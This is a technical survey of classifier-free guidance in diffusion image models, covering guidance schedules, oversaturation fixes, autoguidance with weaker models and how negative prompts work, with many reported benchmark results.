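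Strong guidance also oversaturates colours. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jiang and Ma measured an average colour saturation of 0.33 in real photographs. In their generated pictures, it rose from 0.21 at γ = 3 to 0.47 at γ = 23, passing the real value between γ = 11 and γ = 15. Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the compressed representation in which most text-to-image models work. Guidance makes the numbers that encode a picture larger overall, so the decoder produces stronger colours when it turns them back into pixels. This fits both the outward push and the magnification of features.

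At still higher scales the pictures become distorted, and FID can be slow to register it. Jin and colleagues scored pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, made in ten steps, with the reward model ImageReward:

| γ | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 17.1 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 17.7 |
| 15 | −0.66 | 20.3 |

Between γ = 4 and γ = 10, the predicted human preference collapsed while FID hardly changed.

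### Guiding only at middle noise levels

If guidance does most of its harm at high noise levels, the simplest remedy is to turn it off there. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) first tried this on a toy example whose conditional distribution has two peaks. With exact predictions and γ = 6 at every noise level, one peak disappeared almost entirely. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought the peak back, while turning it off at low noise levels made little difference.

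Large models behaved similarly. At high noise levels, guidance led the sampler toward a handful of "template images" per prompt. At middle levels it made pictures crisper, and at low levels it was largely unnecessary. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore set γ to 1 outside a middle interval and searched for the best interval and scale. For ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels they obtained:

| Model | Best FID, guidance throughout | Best FID, limited interval | γ throughout | γ within the interval |
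|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (small) | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL (large) | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The FID of 1.40 was a record at the time. The large model used guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps, which also saves computation. The improvement came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision, as one would expect if the method restores lost variety. But the best interval depends on the measure. Under a variant of FID that uses features from a newer network, DINOv2, the best interval for the same model was at higher noise levels, with a guidance scale of 2.9.

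One of the paper's side experiments switched guidance on or off at single steps and consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over several steps in a row.

Jiang and Ma's formula may explain all this. In the standard noise schedule, the rate g² grows from 0.1 at the clean end to 20 at the noisy end, so with a constant γ the noisiest stage counts about 200 times as much in the correction as the cleanest. Jiang and Ma propose a schedule in which the extra guidance, γ − 1, is proportional to (1 − a_t)√a_t/g². Dividing by g² evens out the weights. The factor √a_t reduces guidance where the picture is still almost pure noise, and 1 − a_t reduces it near the end, where small errors in the noise prediction cause large errors in the score. The resulting guidance peaks in the middle, much like the interval that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found by search.

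On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with eight network evaluations per picture, the new schedule barely changed FID at an average γ of 7 (67.9, against 67.7 for constant guidance), but it improved variety somewhat. At an average γ of 23, it had an FID of 74.5 and a saturation of 0.33, compared with 82.3 and 0.47 for constant guidance. Interval guidance had the worst FID in this test, 110.9, and a saturation of 0.46. These FIDs are so high partly because they come from only 1,000 pictures. Jiang and Ma gave every method the same total amount of guidance, which meant a scale of nearly 38 inside the interval, whereas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 2 or 3 there on ImageNet. The comparison therefore shows mainly that an interval doesn't make extreme guidance safe.

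Researchers have not agreed on the best schedule. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried smooth curves and found them no better than switching guidance on and off. *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) describes schedules that start weak and increase throughout, to avoid overshooting in the early steps. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* learns the schedule instead, on the grounds that nobody has a principled way to choose one. The limited interval, Jiang and Ma's schedule and the increasing schedules all reduce guidance at the start, when, according to the theory, it does most of the damage to variety.

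### Removing the part that only adds contrast

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, offer a more specific remedy for oversaturation. They consider the clean picture that the network predicts at each step. Guidance takes the difference between the conditional and unconditional clean pictures, multiplies it by γ − 1, and adds the result to the conditional picture. They split this difference into a part parallel to the conditional picture, meaning a multiple of it, and a part at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part only pushes the picture's values toward the extremes, like turning up the contrast on a screen.

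In a toy example, a picture has two colour values, each between −1 and 1. The conditional prediction is (0.6, 0.3) and the unconditional one is (0.4, 0.3), so the difference is (0.2, 0). The part of the difference parallel to the conditional prediction is (0.16, 0.08), and the remainder is (0.04, −0.08). At γ = 5, ordinary guidance gives (1.4, 0.3), and the first value is off the scale. With the parallel part removed, the result is (0.76, −0.02). Both values are now on the scale, and the contrast between them is still higher than in the conditional prediction.

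When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part, the pictures became more saturated and hardly better. The right-angled part alone gave most of the improvement without the saturation. Their full method, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each update and partly subtracts earlier updates:

| Model and scale | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
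| EDM2-S, γ = 4 | 10.4 → 6.5 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, γ = 4 | 19.1 → 9.3 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, γ = 15 | 26.3 → 25.4 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Precision stayed about the same. On Stable Diffusion XL the method corrected the colours but restored almost none of the variety, so the two problems are at least partly separate. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) measured the parallel part at 50–60% of the update's length in a related method that uses a weaker model as the reference. Removing it raised the highest usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3, though the paper still limits guidance to an interval of noise levels.

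Jin and colleagues go further and rotate the predicted picture toward the prompt instead of extending it, which keeps its magnitude within a fixed bound. At γ = 10, this raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from −0.14 with ordinary guidance to 0.97, though few users would choose ordinary guidance at that scale for this model with so few steps. With each method at its best scale, ordinary guidance scored 0.84 and both rotation and adaptive projected guidance scored 0.97, while rotation and ordinary guidance had the same FID, 16.6. The larger benefit of both remedies is that a badly chosen scale does much less damage.

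## Why does pushing away from a weaker model improve the output?

Bayes' rule explains why guidance makes a picture match its label, but not why the picture also looks better. The label "corgi" doesn't specify focus or anatomy, so a blurred picture of a corgi can still match it. If guidance only made the label more probable, we wouldn't expect it to remove broken shapes.

In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras and colleagues isolated the effect with a small network and a toy dataset of points in a plane, where each class forms a thin, branching shape. Without guidance, the network scattered many points off the branches, which corresponds to an image model producing broken pictures. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) at γ = 4 kept the points away from the other class and emptied whole branches, as expected from exaggerating a label. It also pulled the remaining points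 toward the middle of their branches, which the label cannot explain.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" argues that guidance improves the output because the unconditional prediction comes from a worse model. That model has to cover every class at once, usually with a small share of the training. The ImageNet model EDM2-S has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them (lower is better). A worse model spreads its probability more loosely around the data, so the ratio of the better model's probability to the worse one's rises toward the data. Guidance moves samples in the direction that increases this ratio.

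A one-dimensional example shows how pushing away from a weaker model can correct an error without any label. Suppose the real values have a variance of 1, the better model has learned a variance of 1.2, and the worse one a variance of 2. Combining their scores at γ = 1.5 gives an inverse variance of 1.5/1.2 − 0.5/2 = 1, which is correct. At γ = 3 the variance falls to 0.67, which is too narrow. Scaling up the better model's score alone would also narrow the distribution, but in every direction, including those the model had learned correctly. In the toy dataset, this scaling left the outer branches empty.

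*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov et al., 2026) looked for the same effect in CFG on real images. At high noise levels, the conditional and unconditional predictions differed mainly because of the label, and guidance worsened FID. At lower noise levels, the difference was smaller than the model's own error, and guidance improved FID by 4–10%. The paper concludes that the gap in accuracy matters most where CFG helps. The evidence is only suggestive, because at most 42% of the difference varied between two training runs, and the rest could be label information or errors that both runs share.

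### Guiding with a weaker copy

If the gap in accuracy is what improves the pictures, the reference prediction can keep the label and come from a weaker model. Karras and colleagues call this *autoguidance*:

1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Train a smaller copy on the same data and labels, and stop early. For EDM2-S, the copy was one size smaller and received a sixteenth of the training, which added 3.6% to the training cost.
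3. Sample as in CFG, but run both models with the same label and use the weak model's prediction in place of the unconditional one.

Since the label plays no part in the difference, the method also works for models without labels. The FIDs on ImageNet were:

| Model | No guidance | CFG | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 × 512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 × 512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
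| EDM2-S, 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| EDM2-S, 512 × 512, no labels | 11.67 | not possible | 3.86 |

The small model with autoguidance beat the much larger one with CFG limited to its best interval (FID 1.40). Karras and colleagues tuned the scale for each method separately, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, FID favors methods that produce more varied images, and CFG reduces variety. They also did not measure human preference. In their sample pictures, CFG turned an unusual palace into an idealized one as γ rose, while autoguidance kept a wider range of compositions.

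Most of the gain came from stopping the weak model's training early. Guiding with a full-size copy that had less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller, fully trained copy gave 2.13. Limiting autoguidance to an interval of noise levels made results somewhat worse, although the same restriction helps CFG. This fits the explanation, since both models approximate the same distribution even when the noise is heavy.

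Pushing away from a weaker model works well only if the main model is already fairly good. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) gives an example in which autoguidance improved the variety of a less well-fitted model's output but produced outliers.

### Matching and mismatched defects

Karras and colleagues argue that a weaker version of a model makes broadly the same errors in the same places, only larger. To test this, they made two damaged versions of a good model, EDM2-S (FID 2.56), and used the less damaged one as the main model and the more damaged one as the reference.

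| Damage to the main model | Damage to the reference | Main model alone | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% extra input noise | 20% extra input noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| dropout | input noise | 4.98 | no gain |
| input noise | dropout | 3.96 | no gain |

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units. With matching damage, guidance restored the original FID almost exactly, even though the dropout reference had an FID of 15.00 on its own. Results were best without guidance when the damage was mismatched.

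The earlier arithmetic shows why guidance fails with a mismatched reference. Suppose the correct variance is 1 in each of two directions, and the main model has a variance of 1.2 in the first and 1 in the second. If the reference has variances of 1.2 and 2, guidance doesn't correct the error in the first direction, because both models have the same variance there. In the second direction, guidance reduces the main model's variance from the correct value of 1 to 0.8.

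A developer also can't make a useful reference by damaging the main model in just any convenient way. Artificially damaged references did not help an undamaged EDM2-S at all, presumably because its real faults are of a different kind. When the main model had been compressed to lower numerical precision, compressing it further did not produce a useful reference either.

### Making the weak prediction from the main model

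Early snapshots of large image generators are rarely public, so several groups have tried to get the weak prediction from the main model itself. In *In-situ Autoguidance*, Gu and Hou (2025) run the network a second time at each step with dropout on. They argue that this guarantees compatible errors because both predictions come from the same weights. On EDM2-S, FID was 2.57 with this method and 2.56 without guidance, while FID computed with DINOv2 features worsened from 68.6 to 90.1. Gu and Hou present the method as a strong baseline for guidance without extra training, but neither score improved over the unguided model. Sharing weights evidently does not guarantee that dropout exaggerates the model's existing faults.

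Restricting the model's field of view works better. In *Guiding a diffusion model with itself using sliding windows*, Adaloglou, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) cut the noisy picture into four overlapping crops, run the model on each crop and stitch the results together. The stitched prediction lacks information about how distant parts of the picture fit together, so moving away from it strengthens those connections. In their best version, which guides only the overlapping regions, the DINOv2 variant of FID fell from 112 to 53 on EDM2-S. Ordinary FID improved much less, from 2.91 to 2.55, while guiding with an early snapshot of the same model lowered it to 1.79.

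Adaloglou and colleagues describe a good reference as having the "same error but stronger". They tested this by briefly retraining the network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which makes it fit the data more crudely. Using the retrained network as the reference gave a score of 43.9 on the DINOv2 measure, close to the 42.1 from using a smaller, less-trained copy.

*Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a second output partway through the network during training and uses it as the reference, so guidance needs no second run. On a small model, guidance from the fourth layer lowered FID from 30.6 to 19.0, but guidance from the tenth lowered it only from 36.4 to 35.6, probably because that output was already too similar to the final one. The paper's best model reached an FID of 1.34 on 256-by-256 ImageNet, and 1.19 with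 CFG. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) gets a similar intermediate prediction from a finished model by training a small adapter. *SWIFT* (2026) moves the extrapolation into training so that the sampler no longer needs the weak model.

### Do the two models really make the same errors?

Backour and colleagues tested the shared-error explanation on one of the original pairs, EDM2-S guided by the smaller EDM2-XS on 64-by-64 images, using the much larger EDM2-XL as a stand-in for the ideal prediction. If the weak model's error were exactly twice the strong model's and in the same direction, guidance at γ = 2 would cancel the error. But the weak model's error contained only about 0.6 of the strong model's error, plus a comparable error in other directions. The combination closest to the ideal was a blend of the two models at γ = 0.75. At γ = 1.7,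 where FID was best, the squared error was more than twice that of the strong model alone.

So guidance improved the pictures even though it made the individual predictions worse, which counts against the idea that it cancels errors. But the measurements used real photographs with noise added, and sampling also produces inputs that rarely arise that way. Karras and colleagues say the problem occurs on those inputs, so guidance may still cancel errors there.

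The rival explanation starts from the blurriness of the ideal prediction, which varies less than real pictures do because it averages all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise. In Backour and colleagues' simplified model, a trained network has in effect averaged a limited number m of those pictures. Its predictions therefore scatter around the ideal with 1/m of the clean pictures' variance. Guidance with two independently trained networks changes that fraction to

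γ²/m_strong + (1 − γ)²/m_weak

With m_strong = 20 and m_weak = 10, setting γ = 3.2 makes the guided prediction vary as much as the clean pictures. The sampler then moves toward something like one possible picture instead of a blurred average.

When γ is chosen so that the predictions vary as much as the data, the result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.44, close to its published scale of 7.5. The same rule ranked the scales of widely used models almost perfectly. The equation also has a negative solution, −1.9 in the example, which pushes the weak model away from the strong one. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a similar model trained on different data. Pushing either model away from the other improved FID, which is hard to explain if guidance only cancels the larger error. But some pairs, including the one in CFG, work in only one direction, and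 nobody yet knows what distinguishes them.

The variance explanation also has a compatibility condition, since adding random noise of the right size but the wrong shape made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium worse on every measure. Both explanations thus support the narrow conclusion that an example of failure provides useful information if its errors lie in the same directions as the model's own, even if they are not an enlarged copy of them.

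### A reference trained on disliked pictures

A weaker model makes errors because it lacks skill, but a developer may instead want to avoid pictures that people dislike. Users can name the faults in such pictures in a negative prompt. In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a reference model to produce them. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of pictures from which people have chosen a favourite. Swapping the favourite and the loser in each pair trains a model toward what people reject. At each denoising step, this model makes the reference prediction and the normal model makes the conditional one.

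The table gives the share of prompts for which three reward models preferred the picture made with the new reference:

| Main model | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86% | 81% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after DPO | 91% | 83% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 77% | 68% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion XL after DPO | 69% | 72% | 64% |

In a small study with 15 volunteers, the clearest improvement was in fine detail. Longer training on good examples did not fully replace the reference model. After ten times as much DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 21.05, compared with 21.47 for ordinary DPO with the new reference. The longer training did score slightly higher on ImageReward (0.32 compared with 0.31).

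The reference model has to stay close to the main model. If their noise predictions were independent, each with a variance of 1, combining them at γ = 7.5 would give a variance of nearly 100. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how far the reference moves during training and mix some of the main model's preference training back into the reference. With almost no limit, their method lost more than 90% of comparisons on every score.

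A simpler experiment shows the same thing. The main model was DPO-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a reference made from a 60/40 blend of its weights and the original model's won 55–74% of comparisons, depending on the score. *Diffusion-NPO* reports in an appendix that using the original model as the reference lowered three of the four average scores. Doing the same with Stable Diffusion XL produced blurry pictures.

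The content of the bad examples matters too. Mildly blurring the disliked pictures before training the reference improved the results slightly. Shuffling the prompts so they no longer matched the pictures made the results worse, and the new reference then beat the original on PickScore for only 40% of prompts.

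## What does a negative prompt do?

A negative prompt gets its bad reference prediction from the main model itself, by describing the unwanted picture in words. The sampler runs the network on a text such as "blurry, bad anatomy" where it would otherwise use an empty prompt, and everything else stays the same:

ε̂_guided = ε̂(x_t, c₋) + γ · (ε̂(x_t, c₊) − ε̂(x_t, c₋))

Here c₊ is the ordinary prompt and c₋ is the negative one. Take again the colour value that stands at 0.90, with a noise prediction of 0.5 for the prompt and 0.3 for the empty prompt. Ordinary guidance at γ = 7.5 gave 1.8, which implied a fairly dark clean value of −0.53. Now suppose the network predicts 0.6 for the negative prompt. The guided prediction becomes

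0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15

and the implied clean value is 1.42, brighter than the scale allows. The prediction for the main prompt hasn't changed, but guidance now pushes the other way.

The same result comes from taking the ordinary guided prediction and subtracting γ − 1 times the direction that makes the negative prompt more probable: 1.8 − 6.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.15. A negative prompt therefore has no effect at γ = 1, and users can't make the model avoid something more strongly without also making it follow the main prompt more strongly. The multiplier γ − 1 is also the same at every step and in every picture, whether or not the unwanted thing is there.

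### How users took it up

Negative prompts became popular after the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It had a new text encoder (the network that turns a prompt into numbers), and users complained that their old prompts gave worse pictures. Early tests kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the text. With "ugly, boring, bad anatomy" as the negative prompt, a portrait became clearer and its skin more detailed. Adding phrases such as "sharp focus" and "8K resolution" to the main prompt worked less well, and spoiled a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair that the negative prompt improved. But when the main prompt asked for a film hedgehog "smiling with human teeth", the negative prompts gradually removed the teeth, presumably because human teeth on a hedgehog look like bad anatomy.

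Those were single pictures that one person judged by eye. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how generic negative prompts such as "worst quality" and "blurry" affect the image generator PixArt-α. They raised its average HPS v2 score from 29.07 to 30.42. The gain came entirely from anime, concept art and paintings, while the score for photographs stayed at 29.17.

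### Too early and too late

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when a negative prompt takes effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly the network links each word to each patch of the picture. The map for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but took until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

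The network makes its two predictions separately from the same noisy picture, and they interact only when one is subtracted from the other. The negative prediction therefore can't place glasses on a face until the main prompt has produced something like one. Ban and colleagues measured this delay with ten pairs of prompts and ten starting noises. They divided the strength of the map for the negative word by that for the most closely related word in the main prompt. For nouns, this ratio peaked at step 5 and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10, once there was an object to describe.

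They suggest that removal works by cancellation, because both predictions contain the object in the same place and subtracting one from the other removes it. Two pictures with potted plants fit this account. In one, the map for the negative word reached the plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In the other, it reached the plant only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only fine details changed.

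Negative prompts can also backfire if they act only at the start. In one example, a picture generated without a negative prompt contained no glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced a picture with glasses. Ban and colleagues call this *reverse activation*. They argue that subtracting an object's pattern from a nearly uniform background marks out its shape just as adding it would, so the main prediction begins to fill in the shape. The negative prompt cancels this while it is active, but once it is removed, the main prediction continues in the same direction and the object appears.

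To test the first half of this explanation, they used five pairs of prompts and measured how much of the main prediction pointed in the direction of the negative one. The overlap was larger when the negative prompt was active, as the explanation requires. For the second half, they showed that predictions at neighbouring steps are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps. This evidence is weaker because the picture changes little from one step to the next, so the predictions would be similar anyway, and the measurement doesn't isolate the part of each prediction that belongs to the object.

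The remedy is to start the negative prompt later, which protects the rest of the picture but leaves more of the unwanted objects in place. A negative prompt that began at step 1 needed about ten steps to remove an object, while one that began at step 6 needed about four. Starting after step 11 no longer worked. Ban and colleagues therefore applied negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15 and tested this on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, named an object in each original picture and then checked whether it was gone from the new one. The removal rate fell from 63% with the negative prompt on throughout to 54% with the shorter window. (The paper's table labels these two columns the other way round, but the ratio it reports, 85%, fits only this reading.) When humans judged the removals, the rate fell further, from 80% to 65%. The picture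 made with the shorter window was closer to the original than the one made with the negative prompt on throughout 83% of the time.

### The right form of "not"

Even with better timing, the negative prompt still has a fixed weight while it is on. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, show why this is the wrong form of "not". If p(c | x) is the probability that a picture contains the unwanted concept, then the pictures without it follow the distribution

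p(x | not c) ∝ p(x) · (1 − p(c | x))

Taking logarithms and gradients gives the score:

∇ log p(x | not c) = ∇ log p(x) − [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] · ∇ log p(c | x)

The fraction p/(1 − p) comes from the chain rule, because the gradient of log(1 − p) is −∇p/(1 − p), and ∇p equals p · ∇ log p. The factor ∇ log p is the familiar guidance direction, the difference between the scores with and without the concept. So the sampler should subtract that direction with a weight that depends on the picture. The weight is about 0.01 when the concept has a 1% chance of being present, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%.

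A fixed weight w corresponds instead to p(x)/p(c | x)^w. This distribution favors pictures that are less like the concept, even among pictures that almost certainly don't contain it. Suppose one breakfast picture has a 1% chance of containing eggs and another has a 0.01% chance. Neither is likely to contain eggs, so the correct formula gives them nearly equal weight. With w = 6.5, the fixed-weight formula gives the second picture ten trillion times the weight of the first.

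Suppose the wanted and unwanted classes are equally common, with values centred on 1 and −1 and a variance of 1 each. The correct formula returns exactly the wanted class. Dividing by p(c | x) with w = 1 instead puts 95% of the probability in a hump centred on 3, where the wanted class has little data. Larger values of w move the hump further out, and in other cases p(x)/p(c | x)^w has no finite total, so it isn't a probability distribution. Koulischer and colleagues ran samplers on a similar one-dimensional problem. With the exact probabilities, the variable weight recovered the wanted peaks, while a fixed weight missed them completely. They caution that a fixed weight may not fail this completely with images.

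A diffusion model doesn't report p(c | x), so their method, dynamic negative guidance, estimates it during sampling. At each step, the network predicts where the next, slightly cleaner picture should lie, once with the unwanted concept (mean μ_c) and once without it (mean μ). The sampler then draws the next picture and checks which mean it landed closer to:

log p_new = log p_old + (‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_c‖²) / 2σ²

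Here σ² is the variance of the fresh noise. Suppose σ² is 0.02, the two means for a single colour value are μ = 0.90 and μ_c = 0.80, and the sampled value is 0.78. The last term is then 0.35, which multiplies the probability by 1.42. A previous estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.14, and the weight for the next step rises from 0.11 to 0.17.

The estimate starts low, so guidance is weak at first and grows only if the concept begins to appear. This gives the later start that Ban and colleagues found by experiment, without anyone choosing a step. But the estimate is only roughly a probability. A model of the unwanted class alone can be very inaccurate on other pictures, which makes the estimate fall much faster than it can rise. Koulischer and colleagues therefore scale down the changes, add a small upward bias and keep the result between fixed limits.

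They tested the method by removing one class at a time from models of handwritten digits and of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier counted how many generated pictures still belonged to the forbidden class. They also measured FID and how evenly the models represented the other nine classes. When few forbidden pictures got through, dynamic guidance did better on both measures than fixed-weight guidance for all four CIFAR10 classes shown. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that adjusts the weight by a rule of thumb.

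The test with Stable Diffusion 2 was smaller, with five prompts and 32 pictures for each average. One prompt, "An English breakfast", usually produces eggs without mentioning them. Koulischer and colleagues paired it with either a related negative prompt ("eggs, sausages") or an unrelated one ("view of skyline"), and used CLIP to measure how far each result moved from the original. With the related prompt, the fixed and dynamic weights could change the picture by similar amounts. With the unrelated prompt, the dynamic weight fell toward zero and barely changed the picture, as it should, while the fixed weight still altered it, including a teacup unrelated to skylines. Nobody used an object detector to check whether the eggs were gone, so the test doesn't show how reliably the method removes things.

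*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) shows that the correct weight is also extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimated probability when that probability is near 1. An estimate of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and an estimate of 0.99 gives 99, so an error of 0.01 roughly doubles the push when the unwanted concept is most likely to be present.

In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule from a different starting point. They multiply the density of the wanted data by (1 + α) and subtract α times the density of the unwanted data. The result can be negative in some regions, where it is not a valid probability density, but they prove that their sampler never enters those regions. If r is the ratio of unwanted to wanted density at the current point, the guidance weight is αr/(1 + α − αr). With α = 1, the weight rises from about 0.005 at r = 0.01 to 1 at r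 = 1 and 9 at r = 1.8.

In two-dimensional tests, a weak constant weight left samples near the unwanted clusters, and a strong one pushed them into regions with almost no data. The varying weight avoided both problems. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern when they planned routes through a maze with a model trained only on collision-free routes. The model sometimes planned routes through walls, because nothing in its data marked walls as forbidden. To prevent this, they guided it away from a second model of points inside the walls. A weak constant weight still allowed collisions and a strong one made the routes too alike, whereas the varying weight removed the collisions and kept a range of routes. Training the classifier that estimates r took about a tenth as much computation as the original training of their ImageNet model.

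### Writing "without" in the prompt

Users need negative prompts partly because writing what they don't want in the main prompt often doesn't work. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of prompting Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", which almost always produces a man with a mustache.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how badly it works to exclude an object by naming it in the prompt. They collected 200 prompts for which the image generator FLUX-dev tends to add something unrequested, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". With the plain prompt, the extra object was absent from 14.38% of the pictures. When they added "without" and the object's name, it was absent from only 3.88%. The first figure is low because they included a prompt only if the object appeared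 in at least two of four trial pictures, but that selection can't explain why naming the object made it appear more often.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with matching positive prompts and finds essentially no cases in which models invert the meaning. Mostly, they fail to suppress the named object or suppress it only in part. On the benchmark's measure of sensitivity to negation, open models scored below 0.038, and the commercial models GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached only about 0.09. These findings seem to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. "A desk without a lamp" can produce more lamps than "a desk" and still no more than "a desk with a lamp".

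CLIP and similar text encoders handle negation poorly, but that only partly explains why image models do too. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tested eleven models on prompts that mix demands and prohibitions, replacing the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to recognise negation raised the model's accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The image network also has to learn how "without" should change the picture, and it probably sees few examples in training because captions usually describe what a picture contains.

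A separate negative prompt avoids the problem because the word "bathtub" keeps its ordinary meaning and the subtraction does the negating. On the test by Ko and colleagues, an ordinary negative prompt raised the share of FLUX-dev pictures without the object to 71.12%, but image quality fell from 4.73 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. Their method reached 86.88% with a quality of 4.63. A vision-language model scored the pictures and agreed with human judges 91% of the time on whether the object was absent.

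Their method does the subtraction inside the network's attention layers, where each patch of the picture collects information from the words of the prompt, mostly from those that match it best. The method collects this information once from the main prompt and once from the negative prompt, then subtracts from the first result only the part of the second that is at right angles to it. Suppose the main prompt contributes (1, 0) and the negative prompt (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting everything leaves (0.2, −0.6), which removes most of what the user asked for, while subtracting only the part at right angles leaves (1, −0.6). In their experiments, subtracting everything ruined the pictures before it removed the unwanted object.

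In a study, 111 participants judged that 71% of the pictures from this method both matched the prompt and lacked the unwanted object, compared with 36% for ordinary negative prompts. The next best approach, at 52%, was to generate the picture normally and then have an editing model remove the object, but this took about three times as long. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) finds that earlier suppression methods often produce images of inconsistent quality, and instead uses auxiliary prompts to handle words such as "no" and "without".

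### Models that work in a few steps

Many recent image generators need only one to eight steps. Developers make them by *distillation*, which trains a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in dozens. These models normally run without guidance, and ordinary negative prompts work badly on them.

Negative prompting depends on generating a picture in many steps. At each step, the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt start from the same half-finished picture, so they have largely the same layout, and later steps can repair damage from earlier ones. A one-step model turns pure noise directly into a finished picture, so the two prompts produce two different pictures, and combining them gives an unnatural blend. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on FLUX-schnell, a fast relative of FLUX-dev, using pairs such as the prompt "A photo of a person" and the negative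 prompt "male". With one step, the unwanted feature was absent from 44% of pictures without a negative prompt and from 0% with an ordinary one. With four steps, the figures were 23% and 30%.

Their solution, NASA, also subtracts inside the attention layers, before there are two finished pictures to blend. It removed the feature from 99% of pictures in one step and 100% in four steps, while adding less than 2% to the computation. These figures come from a small set of prompts, and harder tests give lower ones.

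NASA subtracts with a fixed weight, which brings back the earlier problem. Guo and Du (2026), in *VSF*, make the weight depend on the picture. In an attention layer, each word has a *key*, which determines how well it matches a patch, and a *value*, which is the information it passes on. Value Sign Flip puts the words of both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative words' values:

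Z = softmax(Q · [K₊, K₋]ᵀ / √d) · [V₊, −αV₋]

Q represents the patches, d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. With "umbrella" as the negative prompt, a patch that is starting to look like an umbrella gives that word a large share of its attention and is pushed strongly away from it, while a patch of pavement gives it a small share and changes little. Guo and Du compare this to noise-cancelling headphones, which play an inverted copy of the sound they pick up.

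If the positive words get a share W of a patch's attention, the result is W · Z₊ − α(1 − W) · Z₋, where Z₊ and Z₋ are what the patch would receive from each prompt alone. The weight of the negative part relative to the positive part is α(1 − W)/W. This has the same form as the correct weight p/(1 − p), with the share of attention in place of the probability, but the two need not be close. The keys must stay unchanged. When Guo and Du reversed the negative prompt's whole representation, including the keys, the method had almost no effect, probably because the wrong patches then responded.

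They tested it on 200 deliberately difficult prompts, such as a bicycle without wheels, using a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A language model that can interpret images gave the scores, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Avoids the unwanted part | Follows the main prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, slower model (28 steps) | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
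| NASA | 0.380 | 0.970 | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, tuned for quality | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
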